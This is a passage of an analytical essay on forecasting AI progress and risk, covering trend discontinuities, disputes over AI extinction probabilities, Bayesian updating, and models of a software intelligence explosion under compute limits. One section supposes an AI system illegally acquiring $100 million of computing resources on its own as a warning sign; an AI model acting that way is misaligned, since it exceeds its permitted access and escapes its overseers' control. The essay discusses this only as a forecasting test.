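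The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The same curve implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

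A technology can matter a great deal without causing a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. It also found none that large in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by how much information people could send and how far. The internet changed daily life without breaking that trend, so steady progress in AI would not show that its effects will be modest.

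### Probabilities without a record or a theory

For some possible events, such as human extinction caused by AI, there is no past series to check for jumps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of this event's probability. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, but they argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. They say a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or from her own judgement.

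Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that there are no suitable past cases for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. They see suitability as a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's odds, while an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. Comparisons for political events are looser, and those for extinction by AI are looser still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

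Next, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no adequate theory exists. Physics can supply one for asteroid impacts, but the future of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some forecasters, such as Cotra, have estimated how much computation AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such comparisons far shakier than those about asteroids. They add that the comparisons don't address loss of control.

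That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the same 2022 tournament that asked about the mathematics olympiad, AI specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the published graph.

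Track records can't settle who is right, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would do better on the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The number is so high largely because they assume that the two forecast different events, so luck affects the scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 forecasts would be enough under the other assumptions, which would still take more than 20 years at ten a day.

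Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that these numbers are mostly guesses, but they go too far in saying that the proposed comparisons provide no evidence. If similarity is a matter of degree, a distant comparison is weak evidence that can still slightly favour one estimate over another.

A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied that probabilities are useful even for events without clear precedents, because they are more precise than words such as "negligible", show how people's views change, and let others see who is repeatedly wrong. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day, and each revises their estimate by an amount that reflects how surprised they are. The first, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand.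 The second, who had given it 80%, moves only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. Multiplying a 1% chance of the attack by a one in a thousand chance that it leads to extinction already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But the mistake rather helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely" instead.

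The reply does not answer the point about justification. Someone can find a probability useful for comparing her views with a colleague's and still think it a poor reason to restrict what others publish. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a response to Norton, argues that the central disputes between theories of induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of induction, not on facts. That seems true of this dispute too, since the two sides want the probabilities for different purposes.

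In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects to a different response to ignorance, the argument that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that "we should take the plunge".

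Alexander asks how people should react if astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. They would have no idea what was going to happen, but that would hardly reassure them. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit and giving each the same 1% chance as an attack would not make them safer either. He also offers two conflicting reference classes for AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human-like species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

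His own rule, which gives a statement a 50% chance under complete uncertainty, has a similar weakness. If people ask separately whether the aliens have come mainly to attack, to trade or to study us, the rule gives each possibility 50%, for a total of 150%. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the fallacy, at least in their main argument, because that argument counts equally against a very low estimate. If they are right, a government also can't justify doing nothing by citing a one-in-a-million estimate.

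### The premise that AI is different

People who expect AI to transform or endanger society often answer historical comparisons by saying that AI is different. The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* argues that their case depends on this premise and that they hold it in a way that no evidence could refute. If a sceptic points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. If the sceptic says that the supply of chips limits how fast AI can improve itself, they reply that a cleverer system would find a way round the shortage.

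In each case, the believer can claim that the future system belongs to no reference class, assume it is intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle, and add whatever other differences the argument requires. According to the essay, this habit is why some well-informed people put the risk at 1% and others put it at 50%.

If a claim fits every possible observation equally well, no evidence can count for or against it. A believer who protects the premise in this way therefore can't cite the latest AI results as support. She can avoid the problem by being more specific. "AI will get round a shortage of chips" is compatible with almost anything, but "AI will double the speed of AI research by 2028 with the same number of chips" could turn out to be false.

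The essay also points out that people with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output. It concludes that armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do even worse. But people can often predict things they can't explain. Nobody could tell from the data whether time or production had made solar panels cheaper, yet forecasters could still extrapolate the price. The criticism applies more strongly to conditional arguments, which depend on getting the causes right.

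A commenter called Luci, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the question, replied to *But AI is Different*. Luci argues that sceptics who compare AI with coerced populations or earlier technologies are assuming that it resembles them in the ways that matter, which is as hard to support as the assumption that it doesn't. Luci thinks both sides should therefore be very uncertain, and that the high stakes then favour caution.

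Norton's theory supports the first part of this reply, since both assumptions need a background fact. Under his theory, the answer may also vary with the question. Another commenter considers earlier technologies a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. That comparison has some basis, because firms have to find money and reorganise work for AI as they did for electricity. But the commenter rejects the argument that AI won't automate all mental work because electricity, television and the internet didn't. AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing such work than those technologies had.

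### When rival theories predict the same past

It might seem that the two sides only have to wait for more evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post from February 2026, argues that waiting may not help. One theory says that AI will end in catastrophe and another says that it will end well, but both may predict the same events until the end. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios (LR) of successive observations multiply:

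final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

If both theories give every observation the same probability, all the ratios are 1. People who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 90% should therefore have the same estimates after 30 uneventful years. This is Goodman's problem again, because a green emerald supports both patterns equally before the date arrives.

The argument applies only to theories that make the same predictions about the years before the end. Suppose the pessimistic theory also predicts a 2% chance of a major accident in each of those years, and the optimistic theory predicts none. Each year without an accident then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98. After 34 such years, the odds of the pessimistic theory have halved, and the person who began at 10% is down to about 5%. If the pessimistic theory predicts no warning signs, a quiet record is not evidence for or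 against it.

If the evidence can't separate the theories, people's conclusions depend on their starting probabilities. These can differ even among people who all prefer simpler theories, because, the post argues, simplicity depends on the concepts a person starts with, much as the length of a computer program depends on the programming language. Formally, a theory's prior halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. If each side's theory is 10 bits shorter than its rival in that side's own language, each side favours its own theory by about 1,000 to 1, so their odds differ by a factor of about a million before they see any evidence. The length of a program that translates between the languages limits such differences, but nobody knows how large that limit is for real disagreements about AI.

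Worse, the same event can push people in opposite directions. In the post's example, a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person takes this as a sign that AI is outgrowing human control, and another thinks it will finally prompt governments to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first person initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the second at 10%. If the news doubles the first person's odds and halves the second's, Bayes' rule takes them to 46% and 5%. In the post's model, if more than half of the new evidence widens the gap like this, the two may never agree.

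The post is too pessimistic about this example. The second person's view depends on a prediction that governments will act, and both people can check that prediction within a year or two.

The post proposes a similar remedy, in which the rival sides look for an event that would have to come before the catastrophe and agree in advance what seeing it would mean. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Suppose the chance of this happening within three years is 60% under the pessimistic theory and 10% under the optimistic one. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6, and someone who began with 10% confidence in the pessimistic theory moves to 40%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and that person moves to just under 5%.

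In early 1939, physicists tested whether fission released neutrons. Szilard was hopeful and Fermi was doubtful, but both knew what the answer would mean. More data on chemical explosives would not have helped, because the existing data fitted both views equally well. The dispute between Chalmers and Thorstad over proportionality can also be tested before any intelligence explosion.

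## A live test: will AI speed up its own development?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so researchers can now begin to check Good's 1965 argument against data. Earlier technologies such as electricity changed the world slowly, which suggests that AI will too, but those technologies could not do the research that improved them. If AI can do AI research, its developers might make decades of progress in a few years.

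Two publications from April 2025 argue for these views at length. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people.

### Electric motors and factory floors

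Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but their factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises a 1990 paper on this delay by the economic historian Paul David. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

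Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. A company develops a new capability, someone turns it into a useful product, people learn to use the product, and finally firms and laws change to take advantage of it. Each step can only happen so fast, and a more capable model mainly helps with the first. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that accompanies the essay, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

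Slow adoption would not by itself stop a laboratory from improving AI quickly in private. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need the further premise, identified in *Lab vs. Life*, that developers cannot get far without feedback from real use. Each round of progress would then have to wait until people had deployed the last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this is why they do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, since a system can improve its own design without removing the obstacles outside the laboratory.

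The essay draws on history, but its forecast depends on this mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor call a causal framework the core of their thesis. Factory electrification is good evidence about AI only if the causes of delay are similar. Some are, since a hospital that wants to rely on AI must still retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. But software needs no new building, and AI, unlike an electric motor, might help a firm reorganise.

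*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay infers too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it will be continuous with past technologies, since the effects could be gradual only at first. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, denies both that firms will be slow to use advanced AI and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

### From automated programming to automated research

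Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) recounts the story of *AI 2027*, in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years and the United States and China enter an arms race. The story rests on a conditional argument. If AI can do all the programming that AI research requires, people should need only a few more years to build AI that can do the rest of the research, and the automated programmers will shorten that time. For example, if people working alone would need eight years and AI makes their research four times as fast, they will need only two. Once AI does all the research, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

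This is close to Chalmers's argument, but it adds dates. The dates leave little time to build new chip factories, which takes years, so most of the early gains must come from better algorithms on existing chips. Researchers call a rapid series of such gains a software intelligence explosion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) suggests that the scenario's fast takeoff may depend on whether such an explosion can occur. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that it could, because the extra research done by AI might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

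### The r condition

Whether it does depends on how much improvement a given amount of research buys. Write A for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that developers get from a given amount of computation. Write X for cumulative research input, which is all the relevant research that anyone has done so far. If both start at 1, a simple model is

A = X^r

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Doubling the research quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises efficiency by only 41% if r is 0.5.

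Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But under the formula, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

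If r is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the previous one | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | more than 500 years |
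| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

With r at 1.2, the model gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, so it must break down before then. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation is an extreme case of the same model, because it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, which amounts to an infinite r.

Full automation matters as much as r, because any work left to people would limit the overall speed, no matter how many AI researchers the chips could run.

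### Estimating r from past research

The *AI 2027* side needs a value for r, and it can get one only from the record of past research. The best-known work on that record is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked, including the 18-fold decline in semiconductors that Thorstad uses to argue against the intelligence explosion.

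That decline is compatible with a high r and doesn't prove that r is below 1, because Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, a little over four doublings of research effort. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes about five doublings of output for each doubling of cumulative effort, since cumulative effort grows at about the same rate as yearly effort when effort grows steadily.

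For the American economy as a whole, r was much lower, at roughly a third, because productivity has grown by 1% or 2% a year while research effort grew by about 4%. A forecaster will therefore expect an explosion if they compare AI software with chips, but not if they compare it with the economy. Chips may be the closer comparison, but their progress also needed ever more expensive factories, so researchers alone cannot be credited with the r of 5.

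In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried to measure r for AI software directly. They first used the number of published papers to measure research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values below it.

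A count of papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Converted into doublings a year, their figures are about 1.9 for spending on computation, 1.2 for staff and 1.6 for software efficiency. They gave computation two-thirds of the weight, because they put its share of the research budget at about that level. This gives

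r = 1.6 / (0.67 × 1.9 + 0.33 × 1.2) ≈ 0.96

The result is so close to 1 that a small error could move it above or below it. OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than its own. Including that research would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this quite weak.

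Other models rely even more on guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* presents a model by Davidson and Tom Houlden. One reader complained that half the inputs to an important estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and feared that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The formulas show which numbers matter, but the reliability of their output depends on those guesses.

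### When the supply of chips is fixed

The table above leaves out the computation that researchers need for their experiments. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would soar while the number of chips stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill show what this could do with a standard economic formula, in which K is computation for experiments and L is research labour:

research input = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

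If K is fixed, doubling L raises research input by only 26%, so doubling research input takes three doublings of L. This divides the effective value of r by three, so the original r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below that threshold.

In that formula, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of chips. A stricter one puts a ceiling on research speed. Davidson discusses it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*:

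research input = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of computation, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace it. K and L both start at 1. When ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and research input approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2 and α is one half, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. That is close to Davidson's figure of about 30 for the speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. If α is two-thirds, the ceiling is less than 8.

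A 30-fold ceiling on research speed rules out an endless explosion, but at that speed ten years of software progress would still take only four months. Getting near the ceiling is hard because, with equal weights, a thousand times as many researchers make research only about ten times as fast.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Davidson quotes Epoch AI, a research institute, as saying it knows of none. Better researchers might also save computation by designing experiments more carefully, which would let labour replace chips more easily than the formula assumes.

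Ho and Whitfill want experiments to settle this. A company could randomly give its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones. If they do, small experiments would be enough to find new algorithms. Running this second test on the largest models would take as much computation as training one, which few organisations can afford.

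### The evidence so far

Events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, according to its team's own grading. If that pace continued, events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The team also estimated that AI had sped up AI software research by only 17% as much as predicted. This shortfall weakens the scenario's argument more than the slower overall pace does, because the later acceleration depends on AI speeding up research.

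Like Kurzweil, Kokotajlo has been more accurate about technology than about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", but say he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, and he agrees.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share in AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution.

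Despite that rise, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are consistent, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, half the work would have to take no time. The calculation is rough, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people can use the time they save on something else. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with a smaller speedup.

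AI can also speed up its own development without the speed-up sustaining itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.8%. The product is 0.4, so each improvement leads to another 0.4 times as large. The improvements shrink toward zero, and together they total about 1.67 times the original one. If the product were above 1, each improvement would lead to a larger one.

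Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seems to be getting stronger. They also distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, because AI could become excellent at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. In that case, laboratories might report rapid self-improvement with little effect on most of the economy.

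Cunningham and Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), blame a lot of the confusion about self-improvement on differing definitions of the term. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says it has not reached this point. A company could be far from that standard and still have a feedback loop that speeds up its research.

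Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows little sign of continuing acceleration. Epoch found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index can't isolate the effect of automated research, because companies were also buying many more chips in this period.

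A steady index does not prove that the feedback is weak either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When it is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If the number is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, improvements grow by only 21% in the first year, which ordinary variation in benchmark scores could hide. Growing budgets can also produce rapid progress while the reproduction number stays below 1.

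Outside the laboratories, firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity, but most do not use it yet. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five more years. But using AI is much easier than reorganising a business around it, and factory owners took far longer to reorganise around electricity than to start using it.

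### What would separate the two sides

In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Many results that look like evidence for one side are therefore about equally likely on both views.

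High benchmark scores are the clearest example. Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions, up from 0.5% for the best model in March. This rapid progress barely favours *AI 2027* over the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor had said all along that a high score on a programming benchmark does not mean AI can replace a programmer. Similarly, neither camp would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

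Both camps also expect that when AI automates only one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck and the overall speed-up will be modest. Both would therefore have predicted Anthropic's 26% and the absence of a sustained doubling in speed.

*AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do all the research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that progress would still be limited by things outside the system, such as the supply of real-world data. If AI did nearly all of a company's research, and software efficiency kept doubling faster on the same chips, that would be strong evidence for *AI 2027*. A short burst of progress that faded as experiments or data ran out would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as would models that kept improving at AI research while their customers saw little benefit.

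A reader of the joint statement asked about an intermediate case, in which AI does 60–70% of the research tasks but people still have to supply the hypotheses and new concepts. Even if AI finished 70% of the work instantly, research would become only about 3.3 times as fast. That would matter a great deal to AI companies and their rivals, but AI could not keep improving itself without people, because it could not do the hardest part of the research.

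Both camps have said what would count against them, though the test may take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. In November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* authors put their median dates for such AI at 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario.

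Measurements inside AI companies could give an earlier answer. The most useful would track how fast software improves on a fixed number of chips, how much of the work people still do, and how well an improvement in one model carries over to the next. Cunningham and colleagues have listed figures that the companies could measure and share. The companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these figures private. But both camps want information about AI capabilities to reach the public quickly, because they agree that a rapid acceleration in secret could be catastrophic.

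## Combining history, philosophy and probability

The measurements that could show which camp is right may take years to collect. Until then, forecasters need a way to use both the historical record and the mechanism, which suggest different futures. Scientists who study asteroid impacts already combine these two kinds of evidence successfully.

### Asteroid impacts

Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to ruin civilisation, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* how scientists can estimate how often one happens. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, then extend this relationship to energies beyond the record. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would throw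 up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and destroy agriculture worldwide. The frequency of impacts at that energy is their estimate of the risk.

As a made-up example, suppose impacts become four times rarer with every tenfold increase in energy, and an impact of some modest size happens once a year. An impact a million times as energetic would then happen about once every 4,100 years (4^6). If the true factor is five, the interval is about 15,600 years (5^6). The effect of a small error in the slope grows with every step beyond the record, much as the effect of an error in the drift does in a cost trend.

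The method works because small and large asteroids hit the Earth by the same process, so counts of small impacts are good evidence about large ones. Physicists can also calculate how large an asteroid must be to cause a catastrophe, which we could not learn from the counts alone. Karnofsky's example of a pan of water combines a trend with physics in the same way.

A forecast about a technology can affect whether people build it, whereas a forecast of an asteroid's path doesn't change the path. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

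Another difference, noted by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that an astronomer can estimate the asteroid risk assuming nobody intervenes, and then ask how much a defence would help. Nobody can do this for AI. It poses no risk unless people build it, and companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell, so there is no clear case of AI development without precautions to compare with.

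### Updating a base rate

Technology forecasters rarely have a single scale that covers both the historical record and the catastrophe, but they can use Bayes' rule to combine a record with evidence about a mechanism. Davidson's method, for example, gave a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 10 to 369. Evidence that is five times more probable if AGI is less than ten years away raises the odds to 50 to 369, or about 12%. Evidence that is 20 times more probable raises them to 200 to 369, or about 35%.

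The forecaster has to estimate the likelihood ratio herself. Suppose a company announces that AI now does nearly all of its research. She asks how likely this news would have been by now if AGI were less than ten years away, and how likely if it were further off. If her answers are 50% and 10%, the ratio is 5. She has no record of similar announcements from which to calculate either probability, so both are judgements.

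She can at least check whether a ratio is believable. No probability exceeds 100%, so a ratio of 20 requires that the evidence had at most a 5% chance of appearing if AGI was more than ten years away. High benchmark scores don't meet this condition for anyone who expected them anyway, as both camps in the Asterisk statement did. If she had given the scores a 50% chance even with AGI that far away, their ratio can't be higher than 2.

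An argument is harder to assess this way than an event. Drexler described a plausible mechanism for molecular factories four decades ago and nobody has built them, so a plausible mechanism is only weak evidence that a technology will arrive soon. A successful test of one of the argument's premises is much better evidence. For example, when physicists found in 1939 that uranium released neutrons, they removed the main doubt about Szilard's chain reaction.

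### Counting the same evidence twice

Two findings with a ratio of 5 each would together raise the chance from 2.6% to 40% if they are independent. If the second finding only repeats the first, the chance should stay at 12%. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how much more probable the second finding is under one hypothesis than under the other, given the first. If it is 1.5 times as probable, the chance rises from 12% to only 17%.

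Longer METR time horizons and better scores on programming benchmarks are largely two measurements of the same improvement, so treating them as independent evidence counts much of it twice. A prior can also include evidence that a forecaster later adds again. When Davidson counted computing power instead of years, his estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected developers to use far more of it. Raising that 15% further because AI companies are spending heavily on chips would count the same growth twice.

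Expert opinion can hide this kind of repetition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the experts got their views from those same arguments. The more recent survey had a response rate of only 31%, and about 68% of its respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. If Fisher and Severini are right, a forecaster who averages Kurzweil's trend with the surveys partly counts that trend twice.

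### How a trend's weight changes with the horizon

Sometimes a forecaster has two estimates of the same quantity, one from a trend and one from a mechanism, and wants to know how much weight to give each. The example below is original, uses invented figures, and combines a standard statistical rule with Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error of a trend.

Suppose both estimates concern the logarithm of a technology's cost τ years from now. The trend's error has a variance of K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the technology's volatility and m is the number of past yearly changes. The other estimate might come from an engineer who has worked out what a mature version would cost, and its error has a variance of σ². If the forecaster gives the trend a weight of w and the engineer's estimate a weight of 1 − w, and the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is

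w² × K²(τ + τ²/m) + (1 − w)² × σ²

This is smallest when

w = σ² / (σ² + K²(τ + τ²/m))

The less accurate the trend, the less weight it gets. The table uses a K of 0.3, ten past changes and a σ of 1.5, meaning the engineer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.5.

| Years ahead | Typical error of the trend | Weight on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a factor of 1.4 | 96% |
| 5 | a factor of 2.3 | 77% |
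| 10 | a factor of 3.8 | 56% |
| 20 | a factor of 10 | 29% |
| 30 | a factor of 27 | 17% |

The trend and the engineer's forecast get equal weight between 11 and 12 years ahead. Suppose that for ten years ahead the trend implies a hundredfold fall in cost and the engineer expects a tenfold fall. The combined forecast is then about a 36-fold fall. Its typical error is a factor of 2.7, which is smaller than that of either forecast alone.

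In this table, the engineer's error is the same at every horizon. That is reasonable for an estimate of what a mature design will cost, but less so for a mechanism used to predict how fast something will improve. If σ is instead 0.15 times the horizon in years, it is still 1.5 at ten years, but the trend's weight rises from 19% at one year to 56% at ten and 65% at thirty. A trend therefore loses weight at long horizons only if its errors grow faster than the mechanism's.

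The weights also depend on estimates of σ and K, which could easily be wrong. Nobody has a long, scored record of conditional forecasts from which to estimate σ. If σ is 3 instead of 1.5, the trend gets 45% of the weight at thirty years instead of 17%. The trend's error may also be larger than the formula implies, as it was in Farmer and Lafond's tests. Doubling the trend's variance, which would roughly match their results, lowers its weight at ten years from 56% to 38%.

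The rule for w also assumes that neither forecast has a consistent bias. Forecasts of energy costs from both experts and statistical models were mostly too high, and the average of two forecasts that are too high is also too high.

The errors must also be independent, which is doubtful when the mechanism forecast itself uses trends, as Cotra's did. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the trend's best weight at ten years rises only from 56% to 61%. But the typical error of the combined forecast rises from a factor of 2.7 to 3.4, not much better than the 3.8 of the trend alone. A forecaster who treated the errors as independent would therefore be overconfident.

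The most serious problem is a change of regime, in which the process behind the trend stops or another replaces it. K measures how much progress varied under the old process and contains no information about the new one. Averaging can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that a trend continues and produces a tenfold improvement, and a 20% chance that AI takes over the research and produces a ten-thousandfold one. The weighted average on a logarithmic scale is a 40-fold improvement, which she thinks is unlikely in either case. She would do better to report both outcomes with their probabilities.

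### Several methods side by side

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky compared the results of reports that approached the question with different methods, without reducing those methods to a formula. Most of the reports came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run at the time. The figures are now old, but they show how he used the methods together.

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
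|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Davidson's priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

The methods don't all forecast the same thing. Davidson's figures are for AGI and the survey's are for human-level machine intelligence, while Karnofsky wanted a date for transformative AI. He treated the survey and the biological anchors as estimates, and used Davidson's figures to help set the "burden of proof", meaning how strong the other evidence would have to be.

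In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains the burden of proof as a prior. He thinks people who call a claim too wild to believe usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look improbable. If a founder says her company will become the next Google, they think of the huge number of start-ups that did not. The founder then has to show how her company differs from those.

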